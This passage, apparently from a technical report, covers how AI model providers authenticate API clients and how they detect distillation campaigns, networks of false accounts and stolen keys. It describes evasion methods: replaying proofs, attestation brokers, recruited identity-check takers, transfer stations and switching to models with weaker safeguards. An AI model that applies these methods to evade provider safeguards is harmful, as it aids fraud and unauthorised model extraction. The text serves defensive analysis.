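{
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://api.example.com/v1/messages",
  "iat": 1791360000,
  "jti": "q7Vd2mXw90LkTz4b",
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)",
  "nonce": "(value supplied by the server)"
}
```

The fields give the request's HTTP method and address, the proof's creation time and unique identifier, a hash of the token and, if the server requires it, a value supplied by the server. The proof's header contains the client's public key.

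The server verifies the signature with that key and checks that the proof is recent and that its method and address match the request. It also checks that the token hash in the proof matches the token it received, and that the issuer bound the token to that public key. Without this last check, a thief could create a new key pair and use it to sign a valid proof for a stolen token.

A thief who captures both the token and a proof could still send them again. The standard therefore requires servers to accept a proof only for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes. Within that time, a server can record each proof's identifier and refuse duplicates. This works well on one machine but is harder for a large service, where many servers behind one address would have to share the record.

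Replay matters more for a model API than for many other services because a DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body. Every prompt to a model API uses the same method and address, so a proof captured from one request would also match a request with a different prompt. At a bank, the address may specify much of what a request does, which would limit how a captured proof could be reused. If the model API's server accepts proofs for 60 seconds and doesn't record their identifiers, someone who captures a token and proof can send any prompts they like during that minute. TLS normally hides both from eavesdroppers, so the attacker would need access to a log or to a gateway that decrypts the traffic.

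A person with access to the client can also prepare proofs in advance by writing future times into them. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and uses them later from another machine. Because each proof contains a hash of the token, it stops working when the token expires. The server can prevent the attack by requiring a fresh, unpredictable value in the `nonce` field, since nobody can sign a value before the server has chosen it. The first request then needs an extra round trip, in which the server refuses the request and supplies the value. After that, the server can include the next value in its ordinary responses.

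A server that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept a DPoP-bound token as a plain bearer token, because the token format requires servers to ignore claims they don't recognise. If a provider adds DPoP support to only some of its servers, a stolen token can still be used at the rest. OpenAI's certificate exchange does not use DPoP, so customers can't use DPoP to make up for the missing certificate binding.

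### Signing the request itself

If the signature covers the prompt, a thief who captures a message can't attach a different prompt to it. *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421; Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) describes a general way to sign parts of a request. The client chooses which parts to sign, arranges them in a standard order and format, and signs the result. The server rebuilds the same text from what it received and verifies the signature against it.

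The standard format is necessary because gateways often alter requests, for instance by reordering their headers. It also gives signed requests an advantage over mutual TLS when they pass through a company gateway. Such a request travels over two connections, and TLS protects only one connection at a time, while a signature on the request remains valid across both.

The freedom to choose which parts of a request to sign is also the main danger. A signature that covers nothing would be valid on any request. The body is covered only if the client puts a hash of it in a header and signs that header. The server must then check both that the signature is valid and that the hash matches the body it received. If it skips the second check, an attacker can replace the prompt and leave the signed hash untouched. Backman and colleagues also recommend testing servers with invalid signatures, because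 a server that has stopped checking signatures will pass every test that uses a valid one.

The signature can protect against replay by including a creation time, an expiry time and a value that the client uses only once. As with DPoP, the one-time value helps only if the server records the values it has received.

AWS has its own scheme for signing requests, which Claude customers on AWS can use. The customer has a secret access key but never sends it. Instead, the client combines the secret with the date, then the region, then the service, to produce a signing key that works only for that service, in that region, on that day. The client uses the signing key to compute a keyed hash over the elements of the request, and AWS repeats the calculation to check that the results match. A thief who steals the signing key can't work out the secret from it and loses access by the next day.

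In most cases a request must reach AWS within five minutes of its timestamp. *Creating AWS request signatures* (2021) notes that replay is still possible within that time. But when the signature covers the body, the attacker can only repeat the customer's own prompt, which adds a small charge to the customer's bill and may reveal another answer to the same prompt.

AWS verifies a keyed hash by computing it again, so it needs secret material that could also be used to create one. Backman and colleagues warn that with any shared key, an attacker who compromises the verifier can impersonate its clients. AWS's newer variant, SigV4a, uses public-key signatures, and AWS stores only the public keys.

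### App Attest for the Claude API

A server can keep a private key secret, at least in principle, but an app on a million phones can't if every copy contains the same key. Apple's App Attest service instead creates a separate key on each device, inside the Secure Enclave, a part of the chip that uses private keys without releasing them. Apple then vouches for the key and the app that created it.

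Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps* describes how an app can call the Claude API in this way without an API key. The feature is in beta. The developer first registers the app with Anthropic by giving an Apple team ID and the app's bundle ID, the name by which Apple identifies it. On the first use on each device:

1. The app asks Anthropic for a challenge.
2. The device creates a key pair, and Apple's service produces an attestation that covers the public key, the app's identity and the challenge.
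3. The app sends the attestation to Anthropic, which verifies it.
4. Anthropic returns an access token that lasts one hour. The token bills the developer's workspace and authorises only calls to the Messages API, the endpoint for prompts and responses.

Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* lists the checks that belong in step 3. The server verifies that the attestation's certificate leads back to Apple. Then it calculates the following value:

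nonce = SHA-256(authenticator data + SHA-256(challenge))

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the plus sign joins two strings end to end. The authenticator data includes a hash of the app's identity and a count of the signatures made with the key. The count must be zero at this point. Apple puts the same nonce in the certificate. If the attestation was made for an older challenge, or if someone has altered the authenticator data, the two nonces differ and the server rejects the attestation.

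The authenticator data now also contains the app's version and a code for how Apple's system classified the app at launch. Code 4 means the App Store, code 2 means TestFlight (Apple's service for trial versions) and code 3 means a developer's own signed build, so a server can refuse a test build of a genuine app. On a Mac, the server should also check a value that shows whether the owner has switched off the system's integrity protection.

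### Attestations and assertions

The app attests each key once. After that, App Attest lets the server demand an assertion, which is a signature made with the attested key over a particular request. Each assertion carries a counter that must be higher than the last, so a server that has accepted number 12 rejects a copy of number 11. Apple also requires the signed data to include a fresh challenge.

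Anthropic's procedure requires the proof when the device obtains a token. The Swift package that handles the exchange requests new tokens as old ones expire, but Anthropic doesn't say what the device signs at renewal, or whether the token is bound to the device's key. If the token is an ordinary bearer token, as its description suggests, someone who copies it from a phone can use it from any machine for the rest of the hour.

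Mozilla uses App Attest in the stricter way for its own language-model proxy. Its code for Firefox on iPhones performs the attestation once, then fetches a new challenge and produces an assertion for each request, which adds a round trip to every prompt. The signature covers the request's contents, so a copied assertion can't be used with a different prompt. In the client code, however, the signature doesn't seem to cover the challenge, which the app sends alongside it, so protection against replay appears to depend mostly on the counter.

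### Genuine devices that work for others

Anthropic states that its tokens carry no end-user identity. They show only that a genuine copy of the app is calling. If one user sends thousands of prompts, the developer pays for them and has to detect the problem within the app. The revocation that Anthropic describes applies to the whole integration and permanently cancels every user's outstanding tokens, so it suits a compromised app better than a single abusive user.

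A determined abuser can get around app attestation without breaking the Secure Enclave. An accepted answer on Apple's developer forum, *How can a compromised device pass attestations*, describes a device set up only to generate attestations from the real app and pass them to illegitimate copies on other devices. These attestations are authentic because they come from a genuine phone running the genuine app.

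Apple's partial answer is to count the keys each device attests. Each attestation comes with a receipt, which the server can send to Apple. Apple returns a new receipt with the approximate number of keys the device has attested over the past 30 days. According to Apple's *Assessing fraud risk*, the number should be low, and the server should refuse any receipt more than five minutes old. A broker's phone that attests a separate key for each of 500 customers would have a count of around 500, while an ordinary phone might have one or two.

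The metric also rises when a user reinstalls the app, and Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) advises developers to assess the risk before they block anyone. More seriously, the metric counts keys, not how they are used. A broker who attests one key, obtains one token and shares it with 500 customers would have a count of one. To catch that, the provider has to count the tokens and requests for each key. Anthropic's description doesn't mention the metric, though Anthropic receives the attestations and so is the party that can request it.

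### Which method stops which attack

As with the signed challenge, none of these methods keeps out an attacker who controls the genuine client, but hardware can prevent the attacker from copying the key. If a server keeps its key in a hardware security module, an intruder can use the key only while they have access to the server. If the key is in an ordinary file, anyone who copies it can sign from anywhere. The "Copied private key" column is therefore based on a key stored in a file, except in the rows for App Attest.

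| Method | Copied token | Replayed message | Copied private key | Attacker controls the genuine client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer token alone | Not stopped | Not stopped | No private key involved | Not stopped |
| Mutual TLS with an unbound token (OpenAI, xAI) | Stopped, unless the thief has another accepted certificate | Stopped | Not stopped if the thief also has a token or API key; under OpenAI's certificate exchange, the private key is enough | Not stopped |
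| Certificate-bound token (RFC 8705) | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped if the thief also has the token or can request one | Not stopped |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Stopped | Stopped if the server records identifiers; otherwise possible for seconds or minutes, with any prompt | Not stopped if the thief also has the token | Not stopped; a server-chosen nonce prevents a stock of future proofs |
| Signed request (RFC 9421) | Stopped if the server requires the signature | Stopped if the server records one-time values; otherwise possible until the signature expires | Not stopped | Not stopped |
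| AWS request signing | No bearer token to copy | Possible for about five minutes, with the same prompt if the signature covers it | Not stopped; a derived key works for one day, region and service | Not stopped |
| App Attest, then a one-hour token (Claude API) | Apparently not stopped, for up to an hour | Stopped for the attestation; apparently not for later API calls | The Secure Enclave prevents copying | Not stopped; the key count may expose a broker |
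| App Attest with an assertion for each request (Mozilla) | No bearer token needed | Stopped if the server checks the counter | The Secure Enclave prevents copying | Not stopped; the key count may expose a broker |

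## Checking who is behind an account and finding networks of false accounts

Someone who signs up under a false name can still use federation, a client certificate and a hardware-protected key, and every signature will be valid. A provider therefore has to check documents, payments and locations to find out who its customers are. It also has to compare accounts, because someone who passes these checks once with false documents can often pass them many times.

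### Identity and business checks

OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its advanced models in April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, as it stood in August 2026, describes two checks, and a customer may face either or both. For the identity check, a person shows an original, physical ID from a supported country and sometimes takes a selfie to compare with the photo on the ID. For the business check, the customer gives the organisation's legal name and address and describes its activities or intended use of the models. OpenAI may also ask for a registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant can act for the organisation, and it may compare the answers with government registers.

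Each person can verify only one account or organisation. This rule probably limits networks of false accounts more than the document check itself does, because every extra verified account needs another person or another forged ID. Customers whom OpenAI does not approve keep their existing access and lose out only on the feature that required the check.

Anthropic asks for similar documents through Persona, an identity-verification company. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the request may appear when a customer tries to use certain capabilities or as part of routine integrity checks. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds two triggers: signs that a customer is reselling Claude without permission, and signs that an account operates from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that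 fail these checks. Checking customers on suspicion spares most of them from submitting documents, but it requires another way to identify suspicious accounts first.

An ID is also weak evidence of where a customer is. Anthropic doesn't sell commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but a passport shows the holder's nationality, not where they live or who owns their company. A Russian developer living in Germany may have only Russian papers, and a Moscow resident may hold a German passport. When someone asked about Russian IDs in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, another user found no official answer and could only suggest trying one.

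A successful check shows that a person with an acceptable document took part once, but not that this person controls the account. In another forum thread, "Organization could not be verified", a customer whose verification had failed describes inviting an alternative account into the organisation, which then passed. That customer may well have been honest, but a dishonest one could do the same.

Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that professional intermediaries generate fake IDs to get customers in China past identity checks and, if the IDs fail, send agents to low-income countries to recruit people who complete the checks in person. A recruit has a real face and a real passport, so better document scanning won't help. The checks still raise the price of an account. At an assumed $20 per recruit, 24,000 verified accounts would cost $480,000, which might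 ruin a small reseller but is less than 1 per cent of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

### Vetting for restricted models

A provider can restrict its most sensitive models to customers it selects. Anthropic first gave only a small number of selected organisations access to Mythos, a class of model with strong hacking abilities, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026). Attackers can't get onto such a list by filling in a form, so they have to compromise or impersonate an organisation already on it. According to OpenAI's verification page, some of its models also require a separate review and named, approved users, even after verification.

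Some evidence suggests that this keeps distillers away. By September Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs against its generally available models and had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But Anthropic could report only the attempts it noticed, and a lab in a hurry may have preferred an easier target.

According to Anthropic, Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, a publicly available model with strengthened cyber safeguards, and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US lab's leading model because they judged the protections there to be weaker. Strict rules on one model therefore protect a capability only if no other model offers a similar one under looser rules.

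Anthropic also argues that advanced biological capabilities require programmes for trusted users, in which the provider considers the account and the institution behind it. It describes researchers who used Claude to design variants of toxins, work that can lead to painkillers or to poisons. The request may be worded identically in both cases, so filtering on the prompt alone cannot distinguish them.

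### How resellers separate the payer from the user

A payment card gives the provider a name, a billing address and a bank that has presumably checked its customer's identity. This evidence is useful as long as the person who pays also sends the prompts.

ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, a study by Zilan Qian, describes what Chinese developers call "transfer stations", which are servers outside China that pass customers' prompts to the provider and return its answers. A developer in Shanghai might pay a station through a local payment system and send it a prompt. The station forwards the prompt through one of its own accounts, which has its own card and foreign address. The provider then has complete records of the station but none of the developer.

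In networks of false accounts, different businesses register accounts in bulk, provide foreign phone numbers for text-message codes, and handle the payments. Anthropic has also found disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from a household. Some relay services use stolen cards and stolen API keys.

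The stations charge 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price, according to Uren. They keep prices low by collecting free sign-up credits, dividing one subscription among several users and sometimes passing off a cheaper model as the one the customer ordered. They also sell records of their customers' prompts and answers to model developers. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, used such records in its training, according to Anthropic. A lab that buys transcripts doesn't need an account, so no check on account holders can detect it.

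Legitimate resellers create a milder form of the same problem. Many companies reach a model through a cloud platform or an aggregator, which knows those customers better than the model's developer does. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) says that US agencies found Chinese labs using cloud providers and aggregators that obscure details about the user. To trace such a customer, the developer needs the reseller's records or cooperation.

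Most users of transfer stations probably have nothing to do with training models. They include students, professors, hobbyists and software developers. ChinaTalk criticises coverage of this market that focuses on a handful of labs. A provider that finds a network of false accounts has therefore found a reseller, but must still work out which of the reseller's customers are collecting training data.

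### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A distillation campaign is the large-scale distillation of someone else's model in breach of the provider's terms.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (prompts and their answers) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it attributed each campaign "with high confidence".

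| Lab | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning; grades for other answers; uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
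| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and the use and coordination of tools | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that matched the company's public product plans |

The grading prompts show why a lab might want outputs other than finished text. A model in training produces several answers to a question, Claude scores them, and training reinforces the high-scoring ones. The lab gets some of Claude's judgement without copying any of Claude's sentences.

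The labs reached Claude through commercial resellers with large pools of accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread its traffic over Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms, and mixed the distillation prompts with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as a group.

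Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. When a large group of supposedly unrelated accounts switches models at the same time, it suggests that one operator controls them. A single account switching is weak evidence of this, because many ordinary customers try a new model on its first day.

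Anthropic had to establish both that the accounts were working together and that a particular lab was behind them. Shared payment cards and matching timing are evidence of coordination, but a reseller's ordinary business would also produce both. The case against the labs rests mainly on metadata that pointed to their staff, along with corroboration from industry partners that Anthropic doesn't name.

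### Why a limit on each account isn't enough

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account. If Anthropic had investigated only accounts with more than 1,000 exchanges, it would have missed the average account in these campaigns.

The average number of exchanges per account differed greatly between the labs. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges went through hundreds of accounts, so even if there were 999, each handled an average of about 3,400. The other 23,000 accounts handled roughly 13 million exchanges, or about 570 each. The 1,000 limit would have caught many of Moonshot's accounts and probably few of the rest.

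Later cases can be compared by day. Uren gives the figures from a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba-affiliated operators of a campaign between 22 April and 5 June 2026. The other later figures come from Anthropic's September report. All the counts are approximate.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | Not given | 667 | Unknown |
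| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 45 | 1,152 | 26 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 3 million | 3,500 | 1 | 857 | 857 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 56 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 20 | 267 | 13 |

Even on Alibaba's busiest day, the average account sent about one request every 100 seconds, a rate that one programmer using an automated coding tool could match. Moonshot's accounts averaged six requests a day, fewer than many people send to a chatbot in a morning.

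A stricter limit would mostly hurt honest customers. With a limit of ten requests per account per day, Alibaba would have needed about 300,000 accounts for its busiest day, and the contract-summarising company from earlier would have to stop after its tenth document. Counting requests across a whole network would work better, but the provider first has to find out which accounts belong to the network.

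### Linking accounts

Any detail that two accounts share is a possible link between them. Four kinds matter most here, and each has an innocent explanation:

| Shared detail | In a network of false accounts | Among innocent customers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment method | One operator pays for many accounts | A company card, or a family's |
| Network address | Traffic leaves through the same proxies | A university, an office or a commercial VPN |
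| Timing | Accounts take turns, or all start and stop together | Office hours, or jobs scheduled on the hour |
| Prompt template | The same instructions recur with small changes | A popular tool that sends the same instructions for every user |

In Anthropic's example prompt, the user asks Claude to be an expert data analyst and to support its insights with complete reasoning. Many consultants might write something similar, but this prompt was suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

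Finding variations requires a measure of how similar two prompts are. Anthropic doesn't publish its method, but a standard one is to cut each prompt into overlapping runs of three words, then divide the number of runs the prompts share by the total number of distinct runs across the two. "Summarise this contract for a lawyer" and "summarise this contract for a banker" each contain four runs. They share three of the five distinct runs, so their similarity is 0.6. Two prompts on unrelated subjects usually score close to zero.

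The next step is to group the accounts, and a careless method can get unrelated customers banned. If account A shares a payment card with B, and B shares a network address with C, software that follows every link will put all three in one group. Suppose B belongs to a student on a campus where 5,000 customers use the same address. All 5,000 will be grouped with A, and if A turns out to be a reseller, the provider may ban them all.

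A more careful system gives rare links more weight than common ones. Suppose the odds that two accounts picked at random belong to the same false network are 1 to 10,000. Suppose also that a shared address is 200 times as common among pairs from one network as among other pairs, and a shared template 50 times as common. A pair with both then has these odds:

1/10,000 × 200 × 50 = 1

For two accounts that share an address and a template, the odds that they belong to the same false network are even, which justifies a closer look but not a ban. If a shared card is 1,000 times as common among pairs from such a network as among innocent pairs, a pair with all three links has odds of 1,000 to 1 (all of these figures are assumed). This multiplication is valid only if innocent pairs come to share an address, a template and a card independently. Two colleagues at a consultancy share all three because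 they work for the same firm, so the calculation would count that one fact three times and produce near-certain odds.

One way to protect such firms is to let them declare the connection. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a control that treats accounts as linked if they belong to the same parent organisation, whether on Anthropic's own platform, AWS or Google Cloud. The API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form so that a customer can send it back with the next message. On several recent models, only the account that received the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, so a banned distiller can't simply move its collected transcripts to a new account.

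A mistake here does fairly little harm. If a company has forgotten to connect two of its accounts, the API leaves out the earlier reasoning and continues, but the answer is slower and more expensive. Anthropic uses account age similarly. On four of its models, only accounts created since 31 August 2026 are barred from editing a conversation around Claude's earlier reasoning, because Anthropic sees the most distillation abuse among new accounts. On two newer models, the rule applies to all accounts. Weak evidence seems enough to justify small inconveniences like these, but not to justify closing an account.

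Finding one group of false accounts may leave others in operation. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and these links led to a shared supplier. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

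### Responses that customers can't see

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. It suggests that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which would spoil the training data without alerting the distiller that it needs a new method. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every customer the provider wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way to know.

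Anthropic had already had trouble with hidden measures. It launched Fable 5 in June with safeguards that users couldn't see, because hiding them let it target them more narrowly and release the model sooner. Within days it made them visible and apologised, admitting that "that was the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A customer who gets an error message can complain, and complaints are one of the few ways a provider can discover false positives.

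EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in an October update that its classifiers could block under 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. On a service with ten million harmless requests a day, that could still mean up to 10,000 blocked daily. Anthropic also says its measures leave distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. These are early results that the company measured itself.

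### Replies, criticism and what outsiders can check

The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web reports that none of them responded to requests for comment. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the embassy had dismissed a similar White House memo in April as "pure slander". China's commerce ministry called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound". As reported, these replies don't address the account numbers or the metadata.

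Other US developers have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek and others used disguised distillation to "free-ride" on its work, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce Gemini's reasoning, according to a second-hand account in Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Exposes 16M Query Theft Campaign by Chinese AI Labs*.

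The most serious later allegations are in Anthropic's September report, which says that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented Claude's answers as their own models'. The forwarded material included live passwords and police data. If this is right, these customers didn't know which company would receive their prompts, and identifying the holder of the Claude account would have revealed nothing about them.

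Critics have mostly questioned how much the campaigns matter. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits vary greatly between capabilities. A lab without its own training data for a skill can gain a lot quickly, but most distillation is the fairly benign work of cleaning and refining existing data. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign improved a model. Anthropic also has an interest in concluding that the campaigns matter, because it has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China and its February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for them.

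Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic's February post contains totals and descriptions of the evidence, but no logs, addresses or account identifiers. Anyone can look up when MiniMax released its models, and ChinaTalk found the reseller market operating openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram. The agencies' advisory provides some further support, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the companies. A court could examine the records, but a Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law offers a clear basis for a claim.

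Anthropic's letter reported 28.8 million Alibaba exchanges up to 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. The September report gave a total of over 151 million from May to July. If both counts are right, traffic from 6 June to the end of July averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day, more than three times the earlier rate. The counts are compatible, since that average is below the reported peak of nearly 3 million. Either the campaign grew sharply after Anthropic discovered it, or Anthropic later attributed more traffic to Alibaba.

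### Objections to identity checks

Customers have two main complaints about identity checks, that they expose private information and that they shut out legitimate users.

A leaked ID scan or selfie is more dangerous than a leaked password because people can't replace their faces. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that Anthropic looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them. These rules limit how the two companies may use the data, but they don't rule out a breach. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* cites users' worries about an earlier reported exposure of ID images involving Persona, and an Illinois law that gives biometric information special protection. It also notes that people have been able to use chatbots under a pseudonym. People who ask about an illness or a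 legal problem may not want their questions linked to their legal identity.

The checks can also fail for trivial reasons. In the forum thread *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer in Taiwan describes submitting a national ID in Chinese for an account with an English name. The system reported a mismatch and locked the form, so the developer couldn't try again with a passport. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a verification result. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital IDs, which some people use every day.

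People with money and contacts get around each barrier. ChinaTalk reports that every new control, from location blocks to live face checks, has led to businesses that help people evade it. A strict check can therefore exclude an honest developer in Taiwan, who has no such supplier, while admitting someone recruited by a reseller.

### Anonymous credentials

Cryptography can partly answer the privacy objection. A provider can verify a person once and then let them make a limited number of requests without revealing which verified person they are. OpenAI's and Anthropic's verification pages don't describe such an option.

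The basic tool is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the early 1980s. It lets the provider sign a token without seeing it. We can show how with the small RSA key from the first section. The public key is 55 and 3, the private key is 27, and this time the provider holds the private key.

1. The customer's program picks a random token, 7, and a random blinding factor, 3. It cubes the factor, which gives 27, and multiplies by 7 to get 189. Dividing by 55 leaves a remainder of 24. It sends 24 to the provider.
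2. The provider confirms that the customer is verified and still has tokens left for the day. It signs 24 with its private key, which gives 29, and returns the result.
3. The program removes the blinding factor by multiplying 29 by 37, because 3 times 37 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 1,073, which leaves a remainder of 28.
4. Later the program sends the API the token 7 with the signature 28. The API cubes 28, gets a remainder of 7 and accepts the request. It records the token so that nobody can spend it again.

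The provider can't match the token in step 4 to the customer in step 2, even though it ran both steps, because it saw only the number 24 when it signed. A token of 12 with a blinding factor of 18 would also have produced 24, as would many other combinations. With numbers of realistic size, every token the provider receives could have come from any customer.

To limit requests, the provider signs only a fixed number of tokens for each verified person, say 100 a day. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a draft design at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the provider issues one credential instead of signing every token, and the customer derives the permitted number of proofs from that credential. Each proof contains a tag computed from the customer's secret and a counter, and the customer also proves that the counter is within the limit. If a customer reuses a counter value, the tag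 repeats and the API refuses the second request. Tags from different counter values look unrelated.

Anonymous credentials protect an attacker running a large campaign as well as the honest customer. Suppose a reseller recruits 24,000 people to pass the identity check, and each may make 100 requests a day. The reseller can then send 2.4 million requests a day without exceeding any person's limit, enough to complete the 16 million exchanges of the February disclosure within a week. If these were ordinary accounts, the provider could notice that 400 of them share a card and take turns through the night, but with anonymous credentials it can't tell which requests came from the same account.

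The API operator can still read the prompts and see that one template arrived 50,000 times. But it can't tell whether 50,000 people used a popular tool once each or 500 recruits used up their daily allowance, and it can't close the accounts responsible. The office that checks IDs might notice a batch of suspicious passports but couldn't find the prompts that followed. Customers can also sell unused tokens, since blindly signed tokens are bearer tokens.

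A provider could recover part of the evidence by giving each customer a pseudonym that changes every day. It could then link a customer's requests within a day and compare their timing and templates with those of other customers, but the pseudonym would not link requests across days. A longer-lasting pseudonym makes networks easier to find, but it also makes innocent people easier to profile. Anthropic's rule that only the original account can reuse Claude's reasoning requires an identifier that lasts at least as long as the conversation. Full anonymity seems most practical for casual use of weaker models, where a day's allowance of answers would be of little use to a distiller.

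## How keys and endpoints are compromised

A reseller or criminal who can't open enough accounts can use other people's instead. According to Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, this is appealing partly because providers close accounts linked to malicious activity and payments leave a trail for investigators. When an attacker uses a stolen key, the payment trail leads to the victim.

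Copies of one key may be stored in a company's source code, on its servers and in the database of a coding tool that its staff use. A thief gets the same access from any copy, but the company can protect only the copies on its own systems.

### Keys in public code

Developers often write a key into a program while testing it, then publish the program with the key still inside. Truffle Security found roughly 12,000 working API keys and passwords in Common Crawl, a public copy of the web that developers use to train language models, according to SC Media's *12K hardcoded API keys and passwords found in public LLM training data*. About 63 per cent appeared on more than one page. One key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains, perhaps because a supplier had built its own key into a product that many sites use. The search dates from early 2025 and covered credentials of every kind, so it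 is weak evidence of how many model keys leak now.

Thieves find such keys faster than most owners notice the mistake. For *LLMjacking in the Wild*, the security company Entro leaked working AWS keys with limited permissions. Attackers first probed them after 17 minutes on average, and after nine in the fastest case. By then the owner has to disable the key, because removing it from the published code still leaves the thief's copy and usually another in the code's version history.

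A vault, or secrets manager, keeps the key out of the code, which contains only the key's name. When the program starts, it proves its identity to the vault, which checks whether the program may have that key, records the request and returns the key. Anyone who reads the published code learns only the name. But the program then has the key in its memory, and a coding mistake can still print it in a log.

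### Keys taken from customers' servers

Many programs read their keys from a `.env` file, a plain text file of settings and passwords stored alongside the program. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation called Bissa scanner that collected these files in bulk. It broke into more than 900 systems through a flaw in React, a common toolkit for building websites. A patch for the flaw had been available since December 2025. The operation's storage held over 30,000 different `.env` filenames from 10 to 21 April 2026. Credentials for AI providers were the largest category and included keys for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Mistral, OpenRouter and several others.

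The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to understand and repair the collection software. Investigators found no sign that Claude carried out the break-ins itself.

The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes honeypots (systems set up to attract and record attacks) that handed out decoy AWS credentials. In late August a machine in Tokyo took one and, ten seconds later, made 19 attempts to run a model on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took one and made a single attempt, also after ten seconds. AWS refused all 20 attempts. The group behind them apparently wanted to run models and had automated the test. A separate group used the same kind of credential to check how many emails it could send.

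Malware on a developer's laptop works in much the same way, by searching the places where people leave passwords and keys.

If a program fetches its key from a vault, the key doesn't need to be in a `.env` file, where a thief who only copies files could get it. An intruder who can run commands on the server can still request the key from the vault under the program's identity. The vault will log the request, but it will look like the program's own.

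An API key cannot stay inside a hardware security module while in use, because the program must send the key itself with every request. A customer who wants hardware protection therefore needs a provider that accepts client certificates or another form of proof of possession.

### Poisoned packages

Most companies' programs load dozens of free packages written by outsiders, and each package runs with the permissions of the program that loads it. If the program can read an API key, so can every package in it. An attacker who gets a malicious version into a popular package can collect keys from thousands of companies without attacking any of them directly.

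In March 2026 attackers did this to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. A company's programs send their prompts to the gateway, which attaches the right key and forwards them to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the attack was part of a campaign by a group known as TeamPCP, which also hit the security scanners Trivy and KICS and a package from the communications company Telnyx. LiteLLM was an attractive target because a server that runs it is likely to have keys for several model providers. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports close to 100 million LiteLLM downloads a month, though the number of users is much smaller because automated build systems download the same package repeatedly.

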